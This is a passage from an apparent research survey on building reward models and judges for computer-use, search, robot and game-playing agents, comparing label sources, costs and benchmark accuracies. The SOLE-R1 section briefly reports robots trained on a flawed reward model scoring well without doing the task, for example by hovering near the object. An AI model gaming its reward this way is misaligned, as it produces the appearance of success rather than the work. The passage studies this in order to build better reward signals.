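Agreement filtering removes runs on which the judges make different mistakes, but keeps those on which they all make the same mistake. Judges often err together, so this could be a considerable weakness. Filtering also removes many of the difficult runs that a reward model most needs to learn from. Sun and colleagues measure label quality only indirectly, through the performance of the trained models, and give no error rate for the labels.

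Sun and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 9 and 35 billion parameters, in two stages. In the first, supervised training, the models learned to write a judge's reasoning followed by its verdict. The reasoning usually came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, because mixing the styles of several judges had made early training unstable. The second stage, reinforcement learning, used about 3,100 further examples, mostly false successes. They chose runs for which the model's most probable answer was wrong but its sampled answers were sometimes right, so that training could reinforce the correct ones. The model wrote eight verdicts for each run, and each verdict received a reward of 1 if it matched the agreed label, 0.1 if it was wrong but correctly formatted, and 0 otherwise.

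This removes human labelling from the training data, but only the finished reward model is small. Frontier models still have the other three roles that a large model could fill. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote many of the desktop instructions, models such as Claude Opus 4.6 carried out tasks, and strong judges decided the labels.

### The 9B model before and after training

| Model | Accuracy | Success recall | Fail recall | Accuracy, hard set | Success recall, hard set | Fail recall, hard set |
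|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B before | 76.7% | 98.9% | 59.9% | 39.4% | 97.7% | 14.1% |
| 9B after | 86.1% | 86.6% | 86.0% | 60.2% | 66.3% | 57.6% |
| 35B before | 82.2% | 92.4% | 74.5% | 51.1% | 83.7% | 36.9% |
| 35B after | 85.6% | 85.0% | 86.2% | 62.7% | 68.6% | 60.1% |

Training raised the share of failed runs that the 9B model caught from 59.9% to 86.0%, and from 14.1% to 57.6% on the hard set. The trained model also rejects more successful runs. Supervised training accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. Reinforcement learning mainly made the model stricter, so it caught more failed runs but rejected more successful ones.

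Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose an agent succeeds in 200 of 1,000 attempts. The untrained 9B model would accept 198 successes and 321 failures, so about 62% of the accepted runs would be failures. The trained model would accept 173 successes and 112 failures, which lowers that share to about 39%. Training would therefore remove 209 failures from the accepted runs but also lose 25 successes. Even with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, about 33% of the accepted runs would be failures. If the agent succeeded half the time, training the 9B model would reduce the share of failures from 29% to 14%.

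After training, the 35B model gained little from its extra size. It was 2.5 points more accurate than the 9B model on the hard set but half a point less accurate on the full set, where it had led by 5.5 points before training. Both models learned from the same labels, so the labels may limit their accuracy more than their size does.

### Transfer to other benchmarks

Sun and colleagues also compared the judges with the human-written checking programs of OSWorld (desktop tasks), AndroidWorld (phone tasks) and WebArena (website tasks). The best judges agreed with the programs on nearly 90% of phone runs. Agreement was within about six points of that on websites and much lower on the desktop. OS-Shepherd was the best open judge on OSWorld and AndroidWorld, and was close to the frontier judges on WebArena. The 9B OS-Shepherd model beat Qwen3.5 397B, about 44 times its size, on all three benchmarks.

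The trained model again did better because it caught more failures. On WebArena, where most runs fail, the untrained 9B model did worse than a judge that rejects everything, while the trained one did at least as well as that judge. But the ability to tell good runs from bad ones, averaged over successes and failures, stayed roughly the same across the three benchmarks, so it was mostly the stricter standard that carried over.

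The training data contained none of the benchmarks' tasks, but some of it came from the same software. The phone data came from a collection built around AndroidWorld, and a small part of the web data came from new runs on WebArena's sites, using the OS-Genesis method. The test is therefore better evidence of transfer to new tasks than to unfamiliar software.

Across eight judges on OSWorld's desktop tasks, accuracy was 76% on runs of up to 16 steps and 57% on longer ones, while the rate of wrongly accepted failures rose from 20% to 37%. Sun and colleagues point out that the last five screenshots cannot confirm everything a long task required. The checking programs also make mistakes, which may explain some of their disagreements with the judges.

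### Better judges and better agents

Sun and colleagues do not train an agent with OS-Shepherd's verdicts, so its value as a reward is still an inference from its accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested that link with other judges. They trained a 7-billion-parameter phone agent on easy AndroidWorld tasks four times, changing only the source of the reward:

| Source of the reward | Accuracy | Accepted runs that had succeeded | Agent's best success rate |
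|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld's own program | 94.6% | 98.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 86.9% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 88.8% | 80.2% | 39.9% |

More accurate judges produced better agents. The program had an advantage, though, because it also measured the final success rates, so the agent trained with it was tested on the same check used in training. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but the agent did slightly better with GPT-5.2, which accepted fewer failures. This is consistent with the idea that accepting failures does more harm in training than rejecting successes, but the evidence is weak because, on the full set of tasks, the two agents tied at the end of training and differed only at their best checkpoints.

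### One frontier model in every role

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) describes *Agent-as-Annotators*, a system that relies on a very large model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The model invents users with different backgrounds, explores a website in the role of each, and writes tasks along with hints about what a correct result should look like. It then attempts the tasks without the hints and judges the attempts with them. In a comparison using 600 trajectories per condition, removing the hints lowered the trained agent's success rate by 2.4 points.

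The judge accepted 2,322 runs from 3,000 tasks on WebArena's six sites. Lù and Reddy fine-tuned a 9B agent on these runs, and its success rate on WebArena's own tasks rose from 31.0% to 41.5%. Gemini 3 Pro itself scored 51.2%. On WorkArena, an office software benchmark absent from the training data, the agent's success rate rose from 33.3% to 51.5%.

The agent reached 37.0% after training on 2,999 unfiltered runs, the same result it achieved with 715 filtered runs. But nobody has compared the judge's verdicts with human labels, so its rate of false successes is unknown. The same model wrote, attempted and judged the tasks, so it could misread an instruction the same way each time. Gemini is also the reward model in this system, so a developer has to keep paying for it to score new runs.

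### What a verdict costs

Sun and colleagues give the example of a reinforcement learning run that uses 51,200 verdicts. Those verdicts would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $68 with the 9B model. The costs for human judges below assume OSReward's figure of 47 minutes per agent run and a wage of $20 an hour.

| Source of the verdict | Cost per run | Cost of 51,200 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
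| People, with OSReward's procedure | $15.70 | about $800,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.084 | about $4,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.045 | about $2,300 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.002 | about $100 |
| OS-Shepherd 9B | $0.0013 | about $68 |

Sun and colleagues report that the 9B model costs 30 to 60 times less than the two most expensive judges. It saves about $30 per training run compared with Gemini 3 Flash, which was slightly more accurate on the full set. The better reason to use the 9B model is that it catches more failures. If an agent succeeds 20% of the time, about 46% of the runs that Gemini 3 Flash accepts would be failures, compared with 39% for the 9B model. Developers can also run the 9B model on their own machines, where they pay for the use of the graphics processors.

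These prices leave out the cost of making the reward model. At the cost per verdict of GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 on OSReward, the 321,631 training verdicts would cost between $14,000 and $27,000 in total. That estimate is probably too high, because the runs in the training data were shorter, but it excludes the cost of collecting those runs and of training on 32 H200 processors. At these prices, the savings from six or seven reinforcement learning runs would cover the cost of the labels. Other developers can avoid these costs by downloading the finished model.

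The earlier estimate that people would need 78,500 hours to label 100,000 trajectories assumes OSReward's unusually careful procedure. Dividing its 800 hours by three readings of each of the 1,128 trajectories the annotators saw gives 14 minutes per reading, including review. At that rate, reading 100,000 trajectories once would take about 23,600 hours, or twelve years of full-time work for one person, but the labels would be less reliable. Labeling the 70,000 distinct trajectories in OS-Shepherd's data with the full procedure would take 55,000 hours.

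### What a fixed budget buys

Cheaper labels are a better purchase only if the resulting model is as good. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) spent equal sums on human and synthetic preference pairs for chat and summarization. They estimate that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30 and a synthetic pair one or two cents. The synthetic price includes using an 8B model to write the two answers and a 32B model to give 32 verdicts on which is better. For chat, $1,000 buys 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

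They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, after which results levelled off or got worse. Results improved more slowly with human data. With $13,000 of it, two of the three chat models beat the best result from synthetic data, but none of the summarization models did.

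Splitting $13,000 between human and synthetic data brought no advantage. With Llama 3.1 8B on summarization, the mixtures won between 52% and 56% of comparisons with reference summaries, against 59% for human data alone and 72% for the best synthetic result. The kind of human data also mattered, since training on pairs inferred from Reddit votes made all three chat models worse.

A 20-billion-parameter model judged these comparisons, and using a model as the judge may favour models trained on another model's preferences. On a sample of 50 comparisons per task, its agreement with two human annotators ranged from 66% to 78%. The annotators agreed with each other on 80% of the chat comparisons and 60% of the summarization ones.

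The price gap is even wider for agents. At the rates above, $1,000 buys OSReward-quality labels for 64 runs or verdicts from Claude Opus 4.8 on nearly 12,000. But a chat preference is partly a matter of taste, whereas it is a matter of fact whether an agent bought the right shoes. A lenient judge also repeats the same error however many verdicts a developer buys. The levelling off that Banerjee and colleagues found may therefore come sooner for agents, though nobody has run the same experiment on them.

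They suggest that small amounts of well-chosen human data might help where mixing by budget did not. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) uses people in roughly this way to find faulty benchmark verdicts. Two models from different companies labelled 150 runs, and people reviewed all 74 on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed. OS-Shepherd's agreement filter discarded about 12,000 trajectories. If people labelled only those, using OSReward's procedure, it would take them about 9,700 hours, less than a fifth of the time needed to label the trajectories the filter kept.

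## April to October 2026: examples built so that the label is known

A developer can also choose the label first and then build a trajectory that fits it, as in the earlier example of a red boots purchase paired with a request for sneakers. ARMAP's altered runs come close to this, but its developers assumed that the changes had made the runs fail. In labelling by construction, the developer writes down a condition for each label and then builds every example to meet the condition for its label.

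The label is then fairly reliable. The greater risk is that building the examples leaves traces, such as an odd date format or a particular tone, and the reward model learns to recognise these instead of the mistake.

### Right answers with weak evidence

The most detailed use of the method is a reward model for search agents, which answer questions by searching the web and citing the pages they find. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes four answers that all give the correct year, 1945, so a program that checks only the year gives them all full marks. The first answer cites two independent sources, and the second cites three pages that all go back to the same source. The third leaves out a retrieved page that contradicts it, and the fourth cites such a page as support.

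Their reward model, CSEG-RM, reads the question, the retrieved pages and the answer, and works through up to six checks:

| Layer | The answer passes if |
|---|---|
| 1 | its main claim cites a retrieved page on the right topic |
| 2 | at least two of the cited pages support the claim |
| 3 | those pages go back to at least two independent origins |
| 4 | the retrieved pages agree, or the answer mentions that they don't |
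| 5, if the pages agree | it claims neither more nor less than they support |
| 5, if they disagree | it says which source takes which position |
| 6, only if they disagree | it weighs the sources sensibly, for example by authority and date |

The label is the number of the first layer that the answer fails, or 7 if it passes them all. Two news sites that reprint the same press release count as a single origin, so an answer that cites only those two is labeled 3.

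Zhao and colleagues first applied the checks to 256 real answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant. All had passed Yuanbao's own correctness test. A third (85) failed at layer 3 because their sources were not independent, and another 85 passed every layer. Only two failed at layer 6, the last check, so a reward model trained on such answers would have almost no examples of that failure to learn from.

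### Building an answer for each label

The tree has nine routes, because layer 5 has two versions and an answer can earn a 7 with or without a conflict between its sources. For each example, Zhao and colleagues pick a route and start from a real question and the pages that Yuanbao retrieved for it. A model finds the main claim and groups the supporting pages by origin. If these pages lack something the route needs, the system adds new pages that supply it. It then makes no further changes to the set of pages and rewrites the answer to fit the route.

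Suppose the intended label is 4, and every retrieved page says that a bridge opened in 1945. The system adds a page that says 1947, then produces an answer that cites two independent pages for 1945 and omits 1947. The label is still correct even though the added page is invented, because it describes how the answer handles the pages it was given, not when the bridge opened. Some routes don't fit some questions. For example, if a route requires the pages to agree and they already disagree, the system skips the question, because adding pages cannot remove the conflict.

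The procedure usually works. When Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1,856 examples built for a benchmark, it placed 92.6% on the intended route. The others were either badly built or misjudged by Gemini.

### Keeping the added pages from giving the label away

The added pages often determine the verdict at layers 3, 4 and 6, so a reward model that can detect them could predict the verdict without comparing any evidence. They were easy to detect in an early version. Zhao and colleagues wrote a simple rule that looked for pages with a date in the standard international format, no leftover web clutter, and fewer than 900 Chinese characters. It found 90.5% of the added pages and never flagged a real one.

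They then matched each added page to the real pages around it in features such as punctuation, date format and layout. After this, the rule flagged nothing, but this is a weak test because the matching removed the features that the rule looked for. A trained detector might still find other differences.

The number of added pages was another clue. Examples with conflicting sources needed 1.30 new pages on average, those with agreeing sources needed 0.77, and those that fail at an early layer needed none. Anyone who could recognise the added pages and counted two would have known that the sources conflicted. Every example now gets the same number, normally two, and the system makes up the difference with pages on the same topic that don't address the main claim.

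Zhao and colleagues also insert the new pages at random positions. When they put the pages at the end, shortening the input to 15,872 tokens cut off every added page in 33.8% of the edited examples, which removed the evidence for the label. Random placement reduced this to 4.9%.

The wording of the answers also hinted at the label. About 81% of the early layer 6 failures used emphatic or absolute wording, so a reward model could have learned to reject confident answers regardless of how they weighed the sources. The instructions for building examples now require a neutral tone, and Zhao and colleagues check each new batch for emphatic wording.

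### A 4B model that outscores its teacher

The training set has 4,607 trajectories. Each one supplies an example for every layer it reaches, for 17,477 in total. Qwen3 32B, an open model, wrote out its reasoning and a verdict for each example, and Zhao and colleagues kept the 14,876 usable responses whose verdict matched the built-in label. They fine-tuned two smaller Qwen3 models on these responses, then trained them further with reinforcement learning, rewarding verdicts that matched the label.

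The table shows how often each model gave exactly the right label, from 1 to 7, on the 1,160 trajectories of the finished benchmark.

| Training | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 42.3% |
| Teacher's reasoning only | 54.7% | 56.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 73.5% | 76.7% |
| Both | 83.9% | 83.3% |

The 4B model scored 83.9% and its larger teacher scored 52.3%, so most of the improvement must have come from the built-in labels rather than from copying the teacher's verdicts. Labelling by construction is attractive mainly because a judge that learns from another model's verdicts also learns its mistakes. Of the untrained models compared, which had up to 1.6 trillion parameters, only the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3-Flash did better. It scored 86.6% but wrote 6.4 times as many tokens per verdict.

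### Constructed against natural answers

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether ordinary answers would have worked as well. They kept the same questions and retrieved pages but had Qwen3 8B write new answers without aiming for any particular label. They chose the 8B model because the 4B one almost never wrote citations in the required form, so about 95% of its answers would have failed at layer 1. Each training set had 7,320 layer examples, and they trained both reward models by reinforcement learning alone, with the same settings.

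| Training data | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 42.3% |
| Natural answers | 60.9% | 56.5% |
| Constructed answers | 73.5% | 76.7% |

Constructed data led to scores 12.6 points higher than natural answers did with the 4B model, and 20.2 points higher with the 8B model. Natural answers still gave nearly two thirds as much improvement as constructed data at 4B and about 40% as much at 8B.

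The two sets also differed in balance. The natural set had only 72 examples of the check on which source takes which position, while the constructed set had about 976 per layer. The experiment therefore shows that a balanced constructed set beats an unbalanced natural one, but not that a constructed failure is better training data than a natural failure of the same kind. A developer could try to balance the natural set by collecting more answers and keeping the rare failures, but this would take a lot of answers, since 256 of them contained only two layer 6 failures.

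The benchmark probably favours the constructed data too. Zhao and colleagues built the benchmark with the same procedure, though from different questions. About 40% of its examples reach the check on attributing a conflict, compared with roughly 8% of Yuanbao's real answers. The model trained on constructed data had seen a similar mixture in training, along with any traces of the construction process that the controls missed. The gap might be much smaller on everyday answers. The labels seem sound, since GLM-5.3-Flash agreed with most of them without any training on constructed examples.

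The benchmark relied more on people and frontier models than the training data did. After Gemini's check, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 tried to reproduce the whole route for each example, and human experts decided which examples to keep. The training examples went through only automatic checks, which removed 378 of the 17,477 before reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues don't name the model that wrote the added pages and answers, so it is unclear whether a small model could write them. They also don't name the labeller of the natural answers, and any mistakes it made would make natural data look worse in the comparison.

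### Training an agent with the scores

If a reward model had only learned to recognise built text, it should be of little use on an agent's own answers. Zhao and colleagues used the 4B reward model to train Qwen3 8B to write answers from fixed sets of retrieved pages. An answer with label y earned a reward of (y − 1)/6, so a label of 4 earned 0.5. There was no reward for being correct. Training took around 300,000 calls to the reward model, and that many calls to a frontier judge would have been expensive.

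Gemini 3.1 Pro then labeled the agent's answers to 512 questions. The mean label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers with a label of 5 or higher rose from 19.1% to 40.2%. The reward model had evidently learned something that applied to natural text.

However, roughly two thirds of the rise in the mean came from a drop in basic failures. The number of answers that failed at layer 1, usually because citations were missing or invalid, fell from 186 to 20. Among the answers that passed layer 1, the mean rose from 3.88 to 4.32. Zhao and colleagues did not train an agent with the reward model that had learned from natural answers, although that would have been a fairer comparison than the benchmark.

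### The case for real failures

The strongest objection to built failures comes from robotics, where reward models score a robot's progress from video. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that these models need recordings of real failures, which most robotics datasets leave out. One of the three reward models they tested, ReWiND, is trained on expert recordings and on altered copies of them, for example with the frames shuffled. The target score at frame t is t/T in an expert recording of T frames and 0 throughout an altered copy.

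The test used robot runs that people had already scored, and measured how often each reward model ranked two attempts at the same task in the same order as the human evaluator. Guessing would give 50%. The three models agreed with the evaluator 72% to 77% of the time on picking up and placing objects. Agreement fell to the low or middle 60s for pouring and for turning objects, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools. In one video, a robot pours nuts from a cup and spills some of them beside the plate, but ReWiND's score keeps rising.

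Tian and colleagues' explanation is that altered expert runs don't contain the mistakes robots make when they respond to what has just happened. For example, a shuffled video of a good pour shows no spilled nuts. This explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't isolate the cause. The other two models also struggled, and neither relied on altered runs in this way. One was GPT-5, prompted to score the frames, and the other was trained on automatically generated progress labels.

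In a second experiment, Tian and colleagues put examples of real failures into GPT-5's prompt. Written descriptions of the failures hardly helped. Adding videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding frame-by-frame scores improved it by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. These examples came from the same tasks as the test, and the researchers did not try built failures in the same prompt or retrain a reward model on real ones. The results show that real failures can help, but not that they help more than built ones. Tian and colleagues also want more simulated failures to supplement real ones.

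### Edited recordings and executed failures

Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct comparison in *SOLE-R1*. They trained an 8B robot reward model on expert recordings and two kinds of synthetic failure. In simulation, a program interrupted expert runs with random actions, and the simulator computed what happened next. They could not do this with recordings of real robots, so they played short segments backwards, which makes the robot seem to undo its work.

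When the reward model was trained with the reversed videos but without the simulated failures, robots trained on its scores much more often found ways to score well without doing the task, such as hovering near the object. Both kinds of failure were synthetic, so whether an environment carried out the failing actions or somebody only edited the recording seems to matter more here, and may be a better way to divide the data than real or synthetic. Leaving out the simulated failures also made the training data less varied, which could explain part of the effect.

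*DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) produced executed failures on a larger scale. A simulated robot picks up objects and puts them in a container while a program disrupts it at chosen moments. To make the gripper miss, the program shifts the point the gripper aims for. To make the robot drop an object, it adds random rotations while the arm is moving. To cause a collision, it turns off collision avoidance. The target score rises with the robot's progress until the mistake and then falls.

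A disruption does not always cause the intended failure, since a badly aimed gripper may still catch the object. The program therefore keeps a planned miss only if the object ends up almost exactly where it started, and a planned drop only if the robot first held the object well above the table.

Together with runs from other collections, this gave 26,579 episodes for training and testing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting 4B model's scores were off by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.289 before training. When the training data included no failures, the error was 0.131. The full model's error on real robot video was 0.259, about three times its overall error but lower than that of any other model tested. Adding the model's scores to a real robot's training raised its successes from 6 to 8 out of 10 on stacking cups, and from 4 to 7 out of 10 on putting a ball in a basket. With only ten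 attempts each, these gains could be partly luck.

Fang and colleagues show that a reward model should be trained on failures, but not that simulated failures can replace real ones. The full dataset included simulated failures and almost 1,500 failed runs by real robots, and the version without failures omitted both. The test labels follow the same scoring scheme as the training labels, so a low error partly means that the model has learned the scheme.

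Builders can also overlook whole types of failure. *DenseReward*'s simulated disruptions include misses, drops and collisions, but none makes the robot put an object in the wrong place. According to *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), models that judge robot videos detect a drop far more often than a wrong destination. Even VLAC-Cut, which was trained on executed runs with failures, setbacks and recoveries, caught few cases in which the robot lost something it had already achieved, although it was the best specialised single-camera model at detecting lost progress.

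### Natural, rule-made and minimally edited failures

For agents that work in text, a developer can combine failures from several sources with fairly little effort. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this in Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of trajectories from tool-using agents, with one trajectory in each pair better than the other. About 70% of the trajectories are natural attempts by various models. The researchers made the rest by deliberately altering trajectories in two ways.

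A program creates some of the examples by following fixed rules. It might drop one of the user's requirements, introduce an error into a budget, or make the agent repeat a failed call without changing anything. For the others, a language model takes one of the best runs and edits only the text that the user sees, leaving the tool calls and their results unchanged. In a shopping task, the agent might open the same pages and buy the same sneakers, but then tell the user, contrary to the product page, that they are waterproof.

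As in ARMAP's speaker example, the reward model has to check the agent's claim against the product page. It cannot learn to recognise a wrong click from such a pair, because both runs contain the same clicks. It can learn this from pairs of natural runs, but those runs also differ in many ways unrelated to the label.

Wang and colleagues try to limit these other differences. They discard edited runs whose length or formatting would reveal which run is better, and they take length into account when pairing runs. In six of the seven groups of tasks, the better and worse runs have nearly the same average length. In the seventh, on refusing harmful requests, the worse runs average 2,233 tokens and the better ones 1,219, probably because helping takes more words than refusing. A reward model trained on those 51 pairs could do well just by preferring the shorter run.

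A panel of frontier models scored every trajectory in this benchmark, and a further check had to confirm which run in each pair was better, so the way a failure was made did not by itself determine its label. Two people independently judged 291 of the pairs, and their agreement was good (kappa 0.71 to 0.86, depending on the type of task). The best judge tested chose the better run 69.96% of the time on average. Wang and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for natural, rule-made and minimally edited failures, so we don't know which are hardest to judge.

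### When a built failure teaches the right distinction

A constructed example of failure is most useful when the mistake is the only consistent difference between it and a success. If the request is for soft-soled sneakers and the agent buys red boots, the failure label is always correct. But a reward model trained only on such examples can learn to compare only product types, and could then accept the hard-soled sneakers that a real agent is more likely to buy. A better example would be sneakers that meet every condition except the soft sole, with a real product page that shows the sole isn't soft.

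Developers can look for unwanted clues by hiding the decisive evidence and testing whether a model can still predict the label. Zhao and colleagues ran a small version of this test by giving a classifier only the number of retrieved pages, which was almost no help in predicting the seven labels. A stronger test would show a model the added pages without the answer, or the answer without the pages. If the model still did better than it could by guessing from how often each label occurs, the examples would contain a shortcut.

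That test cannot reveal failures that nobody thought to build. Finding those requires runs by the agent that the reward model will score. SWE-Gym's verifier did worse when its training data left out the agent's own runs. For OS-Shepherd, Sun and colleagues collected extra failures from real attempts and screened out those in which the environment had blocked the agent. Real failures still need labels, so a developer with a small labelling budget could build most of the training examples and spend the money on labelling real runs, which would show whether the reward model works outside the built data.

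## October 2026: real outcomes against a frontier model's opinion

Some decisions look bad when an agent makes them but turn out well much later. A model that judges such decisions needs training labels that reflect the later outcome, which a frontier model may not be able to predict. Liu, Che and colleagues (2026) tested this in the strategy game Freeciv in *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model twice on the same pairs of game positions, once with labels based on how the games ended and once with labels based on a frontier model's opinions. Only the label source differed, so this is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of label so far.

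### Freeciv and the scoreboard trap

Freeciv players found cities, research technologies, and negotiate or fight with each other. In the study, a language-model agent ran one of four civilizations for 120 turns, and the game's built-in bots ran the others. The game shows a running score for every player. A reply to Arbogast in the forum thread *The score in the Nations tab* lists its main parts: one point per citizen, two per known technology and five per wonder (a large special building).

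This score counts what a player has now, so investing in growth can lower it. Under the rules used for most of the experiments, a city loses two citizens when it builds a Settlers unit, which can found a new city. Here are two invented positions at turn 40. The player in position B has just built two Settlers.

| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 12 | 9 |
| Technologies | 6 | 7 |
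| Wonders | 1 | 0 |
| Score now | 29 | 23 |
| Mean final score in eight replays | 41 | 52 |
| Standard error of that mean | 2 | 3 |

A leads by 6 points now, but B ends 11 points ahead. Liu and colleagues call such a pair a scoreboard trap.

To get the final scores, their system saves the complete game state, starts eight copies with different random seeds, and lets the bots play each copy to the end. The position's label is the mean of the eight scores. This resembles a rollout label, except that bots take over from the agent and the result is a score instead of a success or failure.

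An average over eight games can still be misleading, so Liu and colleagues used a pair only if the gap between the means was more than twice their pooled standard error. In the example, the pooled error is √(2² + 3²), or 3.6, so the gap of 11 is above the threshold of 7.2. If B's mean had been 47, the gap would have been only 6, and they would have dropped the pair.

Traps made up 26% of the Freeciv pairs with a clear gap. Their share fell from 55% in the first tenth of the game to 8% in the last. Across the eight games, traps ranged from 8% of pairs in backgammon to 68% in Othello, where the visible score is the current lead in discs.

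### A 7B judge trained on final scores

The judge, CivTelescope, is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B. It reads text descriptions of two positions, including every player's score and the agent's own gold, technologies, cities and units, and picks the position that should end better. Liu and colleagues trained it on 10,800 pairs. The two positions in each pair came from different games and were at most ten turns apart. Some labels came from the replays and others from the final scores of games the agent itself had played.

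| Judge | Trap pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CivTelescope | 77.5% | 87.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, prompted | 34.3% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 33.0% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 26.2% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 26.0% | 76.6% |

The prompted models did worse on traps than the 50% expected from guessing, mostly picking the position with the higher score. A warning in the prompt that visible scores can mislead raised the frontier models' accuracy only to between 32% and 38%. CivTelescope relied much less on the score. It still ranked 68.7% of traps correctly with all the score numbers hidden, but only 11.3% when given only those numbers.

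Prompted models did better in some other games. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked 81.3% of Othello traps correctly, but only 49.2% of the other Othello pairs. Perhaps its training data included the common advice not to take too many discs early, and it applied that advice too widely.

The score itself ranks every trap wrongly and every other pair correctly. With the accuracies in the table, CivTelescope ranks more pairs correctly than the score does only if traps make up more than about 14% of them. At the 26% found in Freeciv, CivTelescope would rank about 85% correctly, compared with 74% for the score and 69% for GPT-6 Astra.

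CivTelescope's trap accuracy fell to 59.2% under the Classic ruleset, which was not in its training data. Its lead over the best prompted model there, GPT-6 Astra at 48.8%, was within the margin of error. Liu and colleagues also trained the same base model to predict a position's final score directly. This regression model did as well as CivTelescope on Classic, at 62.2%. On familiar rules it was near chance, at 52.0% compared with 68.8% for CivTelescope on the same 200 pairs. But the regression model was trained on only 2,583 positions, so the comparison doesn't settle whether pairs are a better way to use replay labels.

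### The same pairs with two sets of labels

For the main comparison, Liu and colleagues made two copies of 3,592 of the training pairs. One copy kept the replay labels, and in the other GPT-5.6 Sol chose the better position in each pair, much as Llama 2 chose between game messages for Motif. They then trained Qwen2.5 7B on each copy with the same settings. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

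| Test | Replay labels | GPT-5.6 Sol's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trap pairs | 61.0% (48.1 to 67.7) | 39.1% (23.9 to 48.2) |
| Other pairs | 85.9% | 76.3% |
| Trap pairs, best checkpoint of each judge | 69.2% | 44.4% |
| Trap pairs under unseen rules, same checkpoints | 53.1% | 41.5% |

The judge trained on replay labels did better on every measure than the judge trained on Sol's labels. On traps, the judge trained on Sol's labels scored below chance and only about six points above Sol itself. Sol's labels agreed with the replays on 67.8% of the training pairs, but on only 48.9% of the traps among them.

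The size of the difference is uncertain. The two intervals for trap pairs just touch. They also leave out variation between training runs, because Liu and colleagues trained each judge only once. The intervals for the best checkpoints do not overlap, but picking checkpoints by their test results favours both judges. Liu and colleagues also gave Sol each pair in only one order, although they averaged over both orders when testing the judges. Using both orders might have improved Sol's labels.

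On the other hand, the design helped Sol by limiting both copies to pairs with a clear difference in outcome. The researchers needed the replays to find these pairs. A developer relying on a frontier model alone would also have to train on its opinions about nearly equal positions.

### Why the student repeats its labeller's mistakes

A student judge trained on a labeller's answers learns to predict the labeller. Suppose that, for pairs of a certain kind, the labeller picks the better position with probability q and the student gives that position a probability of p. The yes/no loss is lowest when p = q. If the labeller is right 70% of the time and its mistakes are random, the student learns to give the better position a probability of 0.7. Because it picks the more probable position, it is right every time. Now suppose the labeller picks the better position in only a third of traps, and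 the student can recognise traps but not tell them apart. The student learns a probability of one third and picks the worse position every time, and more labels don't correct this because they only bring p closer to q.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tested both kinds of mistake on science questions, using labels with the same overall accuracy. The student became much more accurate than its labels when the errors were random, but hardly improved on them when the errors came from a simpler model whose answers it could reproduce. *Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) proved a similar result for one family of statistical models, in which a student that matches a biased teacher keeps a constant error however many examples it sees. It proposes having the teacher estimate the student's errors instead of supplying the answers, which requires some examples with true labels.

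Replay labels are also sometimes wrong, because one position in a pair may have done better in its eight games by luck. This luck has little to do with the description the judge reads, so it mostly averages out over many pairs.

OS-Shepherd can also learn mistakes that its labelling judges share, but the effect is probably smaller. Its judges only have to recognise what happened in a finished web run, whereas a Freeciv judge has to predict dozens of turns ahead.

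### Turning comparisons into a reward for each step

CivTelescope only compares two positions, but training an agent requires a number for each position. Liu and colleagues get this number by comparing the new position with four reference positions from nearby turns whose final scores they know.

Suppose the reference positions ended with 10, 20, 30 and 40 points, and the judge gives the new position a 90%, 80%, 50% and 20% chance of beating them, respectively. The average chance is 60%, so the new position's value is the score 60% of the way through the sorted final scores, which is 28. If the average rises to 70% after the agent's next decision, the value becomes 31, and that decision earns 3 points.

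The training signal for a decision at step t also includes later changes in value:

A(t) = Σ λᵏ⁻ᵗ [ Φ(k + 1) − Φ(k) ] + λᵀ⁻ᵗ [ R − Φ(T) ]

The sum runs from k = t to T − 1, where T is the final step, Φ is the judge's value, R is the actual final score, and λ is 0.9. The last term corrects the judge using R. Its weight is 35% ten decisions before the end but about 1.5% forty decisions before the end, so early in the game the agent learns almost entirely from the judge.

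The value cannot exceed the best final score in the reference set. If the set stayed fixed, an improving agent's positions would all get the same top value, so the system regularly builds a new set from recent games. It accepts the new set only if its values still correlate with actual final scores. The choice of references matters a lot. In one run, replacing them changed the trend in the agent's training score from a slight fall to a slight rise.

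### Training an agent with the judge

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B in four phases, on games with 20, 40, 80 and finally all 120 turns left to play. Each phase used 768 games and continued training the agent from the previous phase. They compared CivTelescope with two simpler rewards, the final score alone and changes in the running score.

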